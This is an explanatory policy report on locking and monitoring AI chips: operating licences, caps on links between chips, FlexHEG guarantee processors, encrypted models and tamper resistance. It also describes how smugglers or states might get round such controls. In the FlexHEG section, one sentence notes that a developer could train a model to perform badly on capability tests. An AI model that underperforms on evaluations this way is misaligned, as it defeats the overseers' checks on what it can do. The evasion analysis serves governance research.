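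Someone who broke the signature method, perhaps with a quantum computer, could forge licences, as could someone who stole the signing key. Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block in each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. The authoriser and that block would share 10,000 secret bits. Each monthly licence would have to include 50 of them, and the block would choose which 50 at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next licence. With a one-second delay between attempts, trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations would take about a year.

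The opposite danger is that somebody destroys the key, after which no chip could ever renew. Encrypted backups in several places are an adequate answer, although each copy is also another target for thieves. Requiring several key holders to cooperate helps with both dangers, but the number of signatures matters. Petrie's 2024 paper mentions two-thirds of the approved regulators as a possibility. With six regulators, the options include:

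| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief must steal | Regulators whose refusal, or loss of keys, stops renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 of 6 | 6 | 1 |

If a licence needs k of n signatures, a thief needs k keys, and n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chips. A middle value such as four of six protects well against both theft and loss of keys.

It doesn't protect against a false application. At 23,000 signatures a second, each regulator's computers would presumably sign for every chip on an approved list. A shell company that got onto the list would then receive genuine licences without stealing anything. Since a shell company costs a few thousand dollars, this may well be the cheapest way around the lock.

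### The kill switch

A party that can withhold licences can shut down chips in other countries. Nvidia argued in the summer of 2025 that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). That argument applies only partly to licensing locks, which need not be secret and give the authoriser no way to read data or log in to the machine. CNAS also says that operating licences need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. But even if the manufacturer discloses the lock, a foreign hospital whose chips need licence renewals still depends on the party that issues them.

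Permission that stays valid for a long time gives the hospital's government days or weeks to negotiate, but not enough time to replace the country's AI chips. Separate keys for each batch don't help, because the same authoriser holds all of them.

Shared control is the most serious reply, but the table shows that no number of required signatures removes both of its problems. With a deadman's switch, the chips turn off unless the parties agree to keep them running. Ansari describes a proposal in which all, or a majority, of a set of governments must approve licences. If all must approve, any one of them can shut the chips down. Requiring fewer signatures makes a shutdown harder, but it also makes it easier for a few governments to license whatever they like.

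The technical replies deal reasonably well with outages and destroyed keys, and partly with stolen ones, but they don't resolve the kill-switch objection. A country would still have to trust the other key holders, or accept the risk because it had no better source of chips.

### Processors with features to unlock

Intel has sold some Xeon server processors with accelerators, circuits for particular tasks, that work only if the owner pays to activate them. It unveiled the technology in 2021 and later named it Intel On Demand, according to TechSpot. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite it as a precedent for operating licences, and Ansari notes RAND's comparison with it.

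Intel appears to have abandoned its scheme for selling access to locked chip features. It archived the project's public code in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* found no trace of the scheme in the newer Xeon 6 processors. Intel had also tried the idea about 15 years earlier, when buyers of one Pentium model could buy a code to unlock extra memory and faster multitasking. According to TechRadar, that attempt met a hostile reception and ended quickly, and buyers generally expect to get everything in the hardware they pay for.

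On Demand shows that a manufacturer can make chip features depend on permission. It offers little evidence about smugglers, because its customers were ordinary businesses and the processor still worked for owners who never paid. Customers who disliked paying for extras would presumably dislike a lock on the whole chip even more, especially if a competitor sold chips without one.

Manufacturers would therefore need a reason to add it. Petrie thinks they might if it let them sell to customers whom export controls now rule out. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department promise chip companies access to certain export markets in return for specific security features, which would pay for the research without public money. Companies would have to believe the promise, and US chip rules have changed too often in the past two years for them to count on one.

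### Representative Foster's proposal

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to make such locks compulsory. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that he intended to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would require licences to operate advanced chips, and a chip could connect only after its licence passed a check.

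In May 2025 Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, was already planning a single bill to cover both location tracking and a lock that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The lock would be more complex to implement, but Foster said it was time to begin discussing both. Supporters of the Chip Security Act now reassure critics that it requires no kill switch, so a licensing bill would revive an argument they have tried to settle.

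Nvidia privately assured Foster that "of course we can do this," but it was referring to the tracking measures, so the assurance is not evidence that the company could quickly build a lock. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) notes that Foster's party takes control of the House in January 2027. That should help him get a hearing, but the Senate and the president would still have to agree.

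The bill's effect would depend largely on what "connect" means. If a chip needed a licence to reach the internet, a smuggler could run an isolated cluster without one. If it needed a licence to exchange data with other chips, the rule would prevent unlicensed clusters but leave single chips working. Petrie's designs are stricter than either rule, because they stop an unlicensed chip from computing at all.

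The bill would also need to specify whether it covers chips already in use. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock from the start of 2028, unlocked chips would provide a quarter of the total computing power by the autumn of 2029. They would still be as powerful as they are now, and about 20 million of them already exist.

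## How can a limit apply only to certain configurations or uses?

A chip that needs an operating licence stops working without one, whether its owner uses it to read tumour scans or to train a giant model. Most lawful buyers do work that a few chips can handle, while the largest training runs need thousands of chips working together. Some proposals therefore leave individual chips unrestricted and instead limit how many can work together, how much they can do, or what they compute.

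Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 16,384 H100 chips over 54 days. Running a finished model of that size takes about ten chips, roughly the number needed to hold it in memory, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Groups of around 128 chips run it more efficiently, but that is still less than a hundredth of the number Meta used for training.

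### Why large training runs need fast links

Developers usually train a large model by giving each group of chips a full copy of it and a different batch of text. Each group calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then exchange these changes, average them, apply the average to every copy and start on the next batch.

Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and each proposed change takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes. One set of updates is then:

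100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes

A fast data-centre link carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, so it moves the 200-gigabyte set in 4 seconds. A 1-gigabit link, like those in ordinary offices, takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. In Llama's training, each round of work took about 6 seconds. If the chips had to wait 27 minutes after each round, they would be idle more than 99% of the time, and a two-month run would take about four decades.

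Text requires far less data transfer than training updates. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 H100s reading text at full speed take in about 40,000 tokens, or 85 kilobytes, a second. Sharing Llama's training updates at full speed would take 131 gigabytes a second for each such group, about 1.5 million times as much. A speed limit set between these two figures would severely slow ordinary training without affecting a chatbot.

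### Chips that link at full speed only within a fixed set

BIS included such a limit when it asked in October 2023 for hardware that could restrict large training runs. The example in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was a product with up to 256 AI chips joined by fast links. In at least one direction, data could move between the product and anything outside it at no more than 1 gigabyte a second, or 8 gigabits, which is eight times the speed of the office link. Capping one direction is enough in principle, because groups of chips that train together have to both send and receive data. If only the output were capped, an owner could still load a new model quickly.

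Each chip in a set would hold a private key in tamper-proof circuitry and sign its messages so that the others could recognise it. Presumably a chip would open its fast links only to chips with valid signatures. Customers could still train small and medium models. BIS asked how long such products would take to bring to market, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy them.

Some products already resemble sets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, each connected to all the others through switches in a separate tray. A manufacturer could make the rack the boundary of the set.

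Repairs complicate this, though. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% of chips a year, so a set of 256 would lose roughly one chip a year. Someone would have to admit each replacement to the set, and a cheater would try to use the same procedure to add a 257th chip.

A cap of 256 chips would also become looser as chips get faster. Running at full speed, 256 H100s would take about 15 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The same number of B200s would take less than seven months. BIS would have to lower the cap with each generation of chips or state it in computing power.

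Nobody sells chips with this restriction. Ansari notes that the H100 has the fast links but not the cap. No one has published an analysis of which link speed would stop the largest training runs without harming ordinary scientific computing. Burga still recommends selling chips in fixed sets as one way to enforce export conditions, with a delay before the requirement applies.

### Slow links between groups of chips in a data centre

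Scher and Thiergart propose putting the limit in the network equipment, so it works with chips that owners already have. The operator divides its chips into pods of 128. Inside a pod, links run at 400 gigabits a second or more. Between pods, a switch runs at either the usual high speed or 1 megabit a second, and inspectors and cameras monitor which setting the operator uses. The inspectors never need to see the model, the data or the code. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea highly feasible and think it would take less than two years.

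Scher and Thiergart present a cap of 1 megabit a second, or 125 kilobytes, only as an illustration. They started from the 131 gigabytes a second needed to train Llama and assumed that a cheat could cut this traffic 10,000-fold with the methods described below, to 13.1 megabytes a second. They then set the cap low enough to make the cheat's training about 100 times slower. A pod that reads text at full speed needs 85 kilobytes a second, which leaves the lawful user little room to spare.

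Applying the cap at all times would be impractical, because loading Llama into a pod's memory would take about 75 days. The suggested solution is to let the switch run at high speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Someone could cheat by sharing training updates between pods during that period, but each pod would first have trained alone for about 28,000 steps. The cited experiments on infrequent sharing went up to only 500 steps between exchanges, on much smaller models, so the high-speed period probably isn't much of a loophole.

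Someone evading the limit could also split one huge model across the pods, layer by layer, so that the pods pass along partial results instead of full sets of updates. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model designed for this would process 12.5 tokens a second through the capped links. Even if better compression improved that a hundredfold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's did.

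Hidden connections are a more practical worry. A 5G phone can carry around 500 megabits a second, so a concealed radio could get around the cap, and the pods might need metal cages that block signals. The cap also hurts users who work with images. A 250-megabyte scan would take more than half an hour to reach a hospital's pod. Because a hospital sends in large scans and gets back short reports, a cap on output alone would suit it better. A company that generates video would need an exemption and closer supervision.

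The limit's effectiveness also depends on how developers make models. If they come to spend most of their computing power generating practice text for a model to learn from, most of the work would be running a model, which the cap permits. An operator or government that wanted to leave the agreement could change the network equipment. This makes the limit easy to relax when circumstances change, but a poor guarantee that a government will keep to the agreement.

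### Training that shares updates less often

Everything so far assumes that the groups share a full set of updates after every step, but they don't have to. In DiLoCo, a family of methods that Google researchers developed, each group trains its own copy for many steps before the groups compare results, and developers can compress the updates heavily before sending them. The copies drift apart, which wastes some of the computing.

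The table shows how long one exchange takes for the 100-billion-parameter model. The last column assumes that the groups share updates once every 100 steps and compress them 150-fold, and that each step takes 6 seconds, as in Llama's training.

| Link between groups | Full updates, due every 6 seconds | Compressed updates, due every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second (data centre) | 4 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
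| 8 gigabits a second (the 2023 BIS example) | 3 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second (office) | 27 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second (home broadband) | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second (Scher and Thiergart) | 18.5 days | 3 hours |

Groups can keep computing while they send, so an exchange that takes less than ten minutes delays them very little. Only the 1-megabit cap still slows this training, by a factor of about 18. The 2023 cap would make no noticeable difference.

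*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a May 2026 paper by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulates a developer who hides groups of chips at separate sites with 100-megabit internet connections. Each group has no more computing power than 16 H100s. To perform 10^25 operations, the developer would need 34 groups and about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing the same work in one place. A large company or a government could easily afford that.

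Rahman also writes that fixed sets would block the communication that DiLoCo depends on, which is true if the cap is very low. But the 1 gigabyte a second in the BIS example is 80 times faster than the connections in Rahman's own simulation, and the sets could be 16 times larger than the simulated groups. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues had expected only modest, short-lived benefits from fixed sets.

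Slow links do raise costs if somebody can impose them. When Rahman cut the connections to 10 megabits a second, the cost of the same run rose from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Rahman nevertheless rejects bandwidth caps because no regulator could audit every broadband customer. That objection holds for hidden sites, but Scher and Thiergart have declared data centres in mind, where inspectors can look at the switches. A cap there could work even if it did nothing about 16 chips in a rented office.

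Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency figures to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated. The largest real run with these methods that the paper cites, Covenant-72B, used about a twentieth of 10^25 operations. Because small groups of chips can't hold a large model, the simulated developer trains a small one for too long, and the result is only as good as that of a conventional run of about 6.4 × 10^24 operations. The arithmetic behind the conclusion that developers could exceed 10^25 operations seems sound to me, but the costs for much larger runs are guesses.

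A limit's effect also depends on which hardware property it measures. Fifty older A100 chips have about the same computing power as 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so they can hold a much larger model while staying under a limit on computing power. Rahman recommends a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. That would raise the cost of the hidden 10^25 run by about half.

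### The US draft of March 2026

In early 2026 the US Commerce Department considered a draft under which even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported on 5 March. A buyer could qualify for an exemption if the exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from linking with other chips to form a cluster.

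The draft set stricter conditions for larger buyers. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments, and installations of up to 200,000 chips could require visits from US officials. For larger installations, the US government might demand security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

The exemption never took effect. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*). A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration. A serving official told Bloomberg Government that any discussions had been preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

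Operators can remove software from their own servers, so the condition in the reported terms would have depended on the exporter noticing the removal. It was also unclear what counted as a cluster, since manufacturers commonly sell AI chips in servers that already link eight of them. The rule BIS adopted in November 2026 instead relies on its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP and exempts a use, commercial recommender systems, rather than a configuration.

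### A computing allowance that runs out

An allowance limits the number of operations a chip may perform before it needs a new licence, regardless of how the chips are connected. Sharing updates less often during training doesn't help a developer get around this limit, because it wastes operations. In Rahman's simulation, the hidden developer has to perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to get the benefit of 10^25.

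The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and link traffic, and a licence could set a maximum for each. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to build a usage allowance but the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults and firmware can access them.

The larger difficulty is that an allowance doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. The hospital group's 64 H100s could fine-tune a large model within about 18 days, so an allowance that covered a busy year of scans would also cover a forbidden fine-tuning job. The authoriser would need another way to learn what the operations were for.

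### Checking the work itself

Inspectors could start with the operator's records. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre logs what each chip did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on machines that both sides trust. The inspectors then check whether the unexplained chip hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors could also see the code briefly, record the power use and traffic of an approved job, and later compare the chips' activity with that recording. A cheat could try to make training match the recording. For example, if training typically keeps chips 40% busy and running a model keeps them 20% busy, a cheat could train at half speed on twice as many chips. A government might be willing to use the extra chips.

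*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG that would move the check next to the chip. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose computer called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read, encrypt or block it.

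The guarantee processor runs signed firmware containing a set of rules. One rule might require a licence for any training run above 10^24 operations. To apply it, the processor counts the operations on its own chip and exchanges authenticated totals with the guarantee processors of the other chips in the cluster. Without this exchange, a developer could evade the limit by splitting a run across many chips. If the total passes the limit and nobody has supplied a licence, the processors stop the chips. They can also sign a statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything about the data.

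The design leaves open who writes the rules, which could be the chip's owner alone or a group of governments that must agree. The earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) envisaged a multilateral process. The guarantee processor might also have to install an update every three months or so, and would block the chip if none arrived. Whoever signs the updates could then disable chips by withholding them, much as an issuer of operating licences could. Petrie and colleagues list some baseline rules that could limit this power, including a maximum cluster size for small users and certain "irrevocably allowed workloads". For example, a hospital with a permanent right to run its scanning model would be much less exposed to a diplomatic dispute.

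If somebody opens the enclosure, a circuit erases the chip's private keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

A rule that lets a chip only run an approved model would be much easier to apply than a rule against models with dangerous abilities. Training changes a model's parameters and running it does not, so a guarantee processor could compare the parameters in a chip's memory with a fingerprint of the hospital's approved model. Dangerous abilities are harder to check for because a developer could train a model to do badly on tests for them. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

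They are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, though early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules, and strong physical protection could take several years. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. This would extend the limits to some chips already sold, but only if their owners allow the installation.

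### Models that run only on approved machines

A developer can also restrict the model and leave the chips free. It encrypts the model's parameters and gives the key only to machines that pass attestation. This relies on confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data and code in a protected area that even the machine's administrators can't read. The exchange works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the parameters and stores the key on a key server. Anyone may copy the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
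2. The operator starts a protected area on its machine, which creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private.
3. The machine sends the key server a signed attestation that covers its hardware, its firmware, the software in the protected area and the fresh public key.
4. The key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with the developer's list of approved machines and software.
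5. If they match, the key server encrypts the model's key with the fresh public key and sends it. Only that protected area can decrypt it.
6. The machine decrypts the model inside the protected area and runs it there.

The attestation has to include the fresh public key. Otherwise someone could forward a genuine attestation from an approved machine and have the model's key sent to a different machine.

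The main parts needed to limit hardware to certain configurations are commercially available. Ansari writes that the H100 has a protected mode with its own device key, secure boot and attestation, which Intel's service can check. Microsoft's Azure cloud rents out virtual machines with H100s in this mode, and its key-storage service can withhold a key until a machine passes attestation.

Size has been the main constraint. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's protection did not yet cover work spread over several chips, though the company had suggested its next generation would. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or about a tenth of those in Llama 3.1 405B.

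Today developers and their customers choose whether to use this protection. FlexHEG could make it compulsory, because its guarantee processor could block a newly trained model from leaving the chip unless it was encrypted for particular approved devices. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a government could use this to show rivals that its civilian models stay in known civilian data centres. A developer could also give another country lasting private use of a model without letting anyone there copy it or remove its safeguards.

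The US government has already considered similar security conditions. Under the Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, approved data centres in middle-tier countries would have needed extensive security measures from 2026 to host the most advanced models.

Unlike an operating licence, a withheld key stops only one model, and the owner can still use the chips for anything else. It also takes effect slowly, because a machine that already has the key can keep running the model until it restarts, unless the software makes the machine request the key again. Withholding a key cannot restrict models that developers have already published, such as Llama 3.1, which anyone with enough chips can download and run.

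## How well do hardware and software locks hold?

Operating licences, caps on linked chips and encrypted models depend on hardware that may be in a building owned by the party it restricts. That party can open the chips, buy spares to practise on and take as long as it likes. How well a lock holds therefore depends on how much the party can spend, how many chips it needs and whether it minds getting caught.

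### Who might attack a lock

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) ranks attackers on a three-level scale taken from CNAS. Attackers at the lowest level spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery. Those at the middle level will spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery, and those at the highest level spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

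A reseller in Singapore who neglects to check a buyer belongs on the lowest step, because it does not want to alter the chips. A smuggling ring has more money and more reason to alter them. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that illegal shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each. That sum would buy about 3,300 H100s at about $30,000 each. Even if a ring has no laboratory, its customers may have one, and it could buy a method of unlocking chips from someone else.

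Petrie designed the off-switch with thousands of separate locks mainly to resist a covert project with $1 billion and its own hardware experts. A state is more dangerous because it may own laboratories that specialise in taking chips apart and may not try to hide its work. It could also have been involved in making the chips, which Ansari considers the more serious threat because a weakness planted during design or manufacture ends up in every chip of the production run.

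### Breaking one chip and breaking 10,000

Security researchers usually call a lock broken when somebody has opened it once. For AI chips, the cost of repeating the attack matters more.

Suppose unlocking a chip takes a technician with specialised equipment one working day and ruins one chip in five. A researcher who wants to show that the lock can be broken needs a few days and a few chips. A covert project that needs 10,000 working chips has to buy 12,500, employ about 50 technicians for a year and lose 2,500 chips worth $75 million. A billion-dollar project could pay for that, though it would be delayed by a year and have 50 more people who might reveal it.

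Somebody who wants only 758 H100s, the number needed to cross the BIS threshold for remote access, would need four technicians for a year and would ruin fewer than 200 chips. A lock of this kind therefore protects much less against small clusters than against large ones.

Ansari thinks that altering or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. That is probably right if each chip takes a month, since 10,000 chips would then need about 1,000 technicians for a year, but it seems too confident if each chip takes a day.

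If an attack is carried out in software, unlocking each additional chip takes almost no extra effort. The same is true if all the chips share a secret that an attacker can extract from any one of them. Designers can avoid a shared secret by giving every chip its own key, but they have found it harder to rule out software flaws.

### The record of locks already sold

Nvidia, Microsoft, Nintendo and Apple have all sold machines that restrict what their owners may do with them. In every case the owner had the machine at home or in a data centre and could work on it undisturbed.

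| Limit | Aim | How long it held | What the maker could repair later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limiter (2021) | Make graphics cards less attractive to cryptocurrency miners | In part, for a little over a year | Its own mistakes, and the design of new cards |
| Nvidia's data-centre clause (2017) | Make data centres buy dearer cards | Still in force, but only on paper | The wording |
| Xbox One (2013) | Stop piracy and cheating | More than 12 years | Nothing on the 2013 model; the break doesn't work on later ones |
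| Nintendo Switch (2017) | Run only approved software | 13 months | New consoles, but none already sold |
| iPhone (since 2007) | Run only approved software | Hobbyists often broke it until the mid-2010s, and rarely do now | Most flaws, through updates |

Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter is the closest precedent for a limit on use. Miners were buying graphics cards intended for gamers, so Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the new RTX 3060 would mine at half speed. An Nvidia spokesman said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware "prevents removal" of the limit, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

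Within about three weeks of releasing the RTX 3060, Nvidia accidentally removed the card's limit on Ethereum mining. A driver for developers contained internal code that lifted the limit on some machines, and Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that a later driver restored it. Miners then used their own software to recover about 70% of full speed. In May 2022 the company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on the RTX 3080 Ti, raising it from about 86 million to 117 million calculations a second, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Nvidia had built a revised limiter into its newest cards, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported shortly afterwards that NiceHash had bypassed most of that limiter too.

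The limiter slowed miners for much of the period when it mattered, because it didn't fail completely until Ethereum, the main currency people mined with these cards, was about to abandon mining. But makers of mining software, who had far less money than a billion-dollar project, defeated it, and every owner of an affected card could download their workaround.

Nvidia's ban on using its consumer GeForce drivers in data centres is a contract term that no hardware or software lock enforces. Nvidia added it to the driver licence in December 2017, with an exception for cryptocurrency mining, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017). The current licence, dated February 2025, still says that the GeForce software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically and must destroy all copies of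 the software.

The clause probably influences companies that Nvidia could sue or refuse to supply, but it has had little visible effect in China. A factory manager there told the Financial Times that workers had taken apart more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in one December to rebuild them for AI (Data Center Dynamics, *Chinese factories repurposing Nvidia gaming chips for AI to bypass sanctions*). Tom's Hardware later reported that some Chinese AI data centres held large stocks of such cards and were reselling them (*Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*).

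Game consoles give the best evidence that a lock can hold even when the attacker owns the device. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), Microsoft security engineer Chen said that people had modified every earlier console to run pirated games. Microsoft therefore designed the Xbox One assuming that its owner would attack it, and the console treats even the contents of its own memory as untrustworthy. Its protections held until March 2026, when a researcher presented a hack that Microsoft cannot fix with software. According to Pure Xbox's *Xbox One receives its first major hack after 12plus years* (2026), the hack works only on the 2013 model and requires several difficult changes to each console. It would therefore take a lot of work to unlock consoles in large numbers.

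The Nintendo Switch had the same kind of owner and a similar aim, but its lock failed in April 2018 because of a coding mistake in its Nvidia chip. Nintendo had sold about 15 million of the consoles, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*. SiliconANGLE (2018) quoted the researcher who found the flaw as saying that chips could be corrected only before they left the factory. Careful design can keep a lock secure for many years, but a single mistake in the part of a chip that nobody can rewrite can defeat it at once.

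Schneier's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* discussed a similarly permanent flaw in 2019, which affected every model from the iPhone 5s to the iPhone X. Apple could not fix those phones, but it stopped offering them new versions of its operating system, according to Corellium's *iOS/iPadOS 26 and the “Trust, but Can’t Verify” Crisis*. Public attacks on newer phones have mostly stopped. In 2025, iDownloadBlog's *Jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past* reported that nobody had published a way to unlock any system newer than iOS 16, which Apple released in 2022.

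Some people may still be able to do it. iVerify, which sells phone security and so has an interest in the subject, says the work has moved from hobbyists to commercial firms that keep their methods secret. Those firms mostly want to get into other people's phones, which is a different task from unlocking one's own. Still, a regulator could not conclude that no attacks on AI chips had succeeded just because it had heard of none.

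Attackers will try harder to break locks on AI chips than on consoles and phones, because far more money is at stake. But the Xbox One's lock held for longer than an AI chip stays valuable, so a lock on an AI chip doesn't need to last forever. Software updates help less than they do with phones, because iPhone owners want Apple's new software, whereas someone with a smuggled cluster can refuse Nvidia's.

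### How secure AI chips are now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for doubt, based on interviews with 18 experts and a literature review. It describes six ways states could check each other's compliance with AI rules. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices, which read the traffic between chips or measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage.

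For now, Baker and colleagues trust the features inside the chips least. They cite a graduate student who defeated a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 flaws found in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and AMD. (Such counts partly reflect how hard people looked, and a chip with no known flaws may be one that no outsider has examined.) Hardware-security academics told Baker's team that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia offered no general reward for reporting flaws. Many of the experts thought a separate module used only for security would help, but Nvidia's AI chips relied on a processor with wider duties.

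Weak locks are partly a commercial choice. Security checks can slow a chip down or delay its release, and customers pay for speed. One expert called it "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. If that is right, companies will build better locks only if the law requires them or a large buyer insists on them.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the H100 cannot keep a sealed record of its own use, and that Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its protected mode is meant to withstand. Cloud customers can reasonably rely on that mode to keep a provider's staff away from their data, but a regulator has much less reason to rely on it against an owner with a laboratory. Attestation, and therefore much of location checking, depends on the same keys as the protected mode.

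### What tamper resistance could achieve

O'Gara and colleagues are more hopeful, but the two papers don't contradict each other. Baker and colleagues mostly judge the chips on sale, while O'Gara and colleagues ask what engineers could build. The O'Gara paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop with hardware security specialists, and Gabriel Kulp is an author of both papers.

Policy papers often blur the terms for different kinds of tamper protection. A tamper-proof device defeats every relevant attacker. A tamper-resistant device makes an attack too expensive for some of them. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. A device may also respond to tampering, for example by erasing its keys when somebody opens the case.

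Companies already sell small security modules that erase their keys in this way. Another idea is to derive the key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes the irregularities, so the key can't be recreated. This protection works without a battery, which would help with chips in transit, since they have no power.

Engineers developed most of these methods for smart cards and other small, cool devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat while keeping attackers out. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want researchers to test existing protections on high-performance chips, which is hard without the chip designers' help. They also want tests of whether today's secure memory, counters and start-up checks still work when the chip's owner is the attacker. Attacks may become easier over time, because some of the laboratory tools for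 examining and altering chips are getting cheaper.

False alarms could be as much of an obstacle as attacks. If each enclosure wrongly disabled its chip once in 100 years, a cluster of 16,384 chips, the size Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, would lose about 164 chips a year to false alarms. Ordinary faults would disable only about 74, at the 0.45% annual failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite. The locks would therefore roughly triple the number of chips lost, which few companies would accept.

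Independent checking also needs work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which areas of AI security mattered most. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh, and a tamper-proof module for protecting AI models ranked eighth. Such a module would protect the owner's secrets, whereas an operating licence has to hold even when the owner tries to bypass it, but much of the engineering would carry over.

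Tamper evidence looks like the most realistic goal for the next few years. Ansari compares it with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which look for signs of interference but aren't expected to make it impossible. Tamper evidence deters only people who fear discovery and let inspectors in.

### Chips already sold

Better designs can't fix existing chips, and there are about 20 million of those at the frontier. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. At the same price, replacing all 20 million would cost $600 billion. No government is likely to pay that, so regulators would have to wait for the old chips to go out of use.

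O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts about three years, and suggest that this turnover limits the damage from any flaw, because attackers have to start again with each generation. Three years now looks short, since specialist clouds still charged $2 to $3.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100 in September 2026, about four years after it began shipping.

Chips also wear out slowly. If 0.45% failed each year, about 96% would still work after ten years, although failures probably rise with age. Owners mostly retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A company that can't legally buy newer chips has less reason to retire its old ones, so unlocked chips are likely to stay in use longest among the buyers the limits are meant to restrain.

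Locks that can resist a serious attacker would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy. If the work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Besides firmware updates, which owners can refuse, Baker and colleagues suggest fitting network taps and power sensors to existing machines. But someone has to enter the building to fit them, and each side would want to inspect the other's devices for hidden functions.

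### Which limits suit which adversary

| Adversary | What can restrain it with current technology | What people still have to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Careless reseller | Contract terms, customer checks, signed location reports | Very little beyond spot checks |
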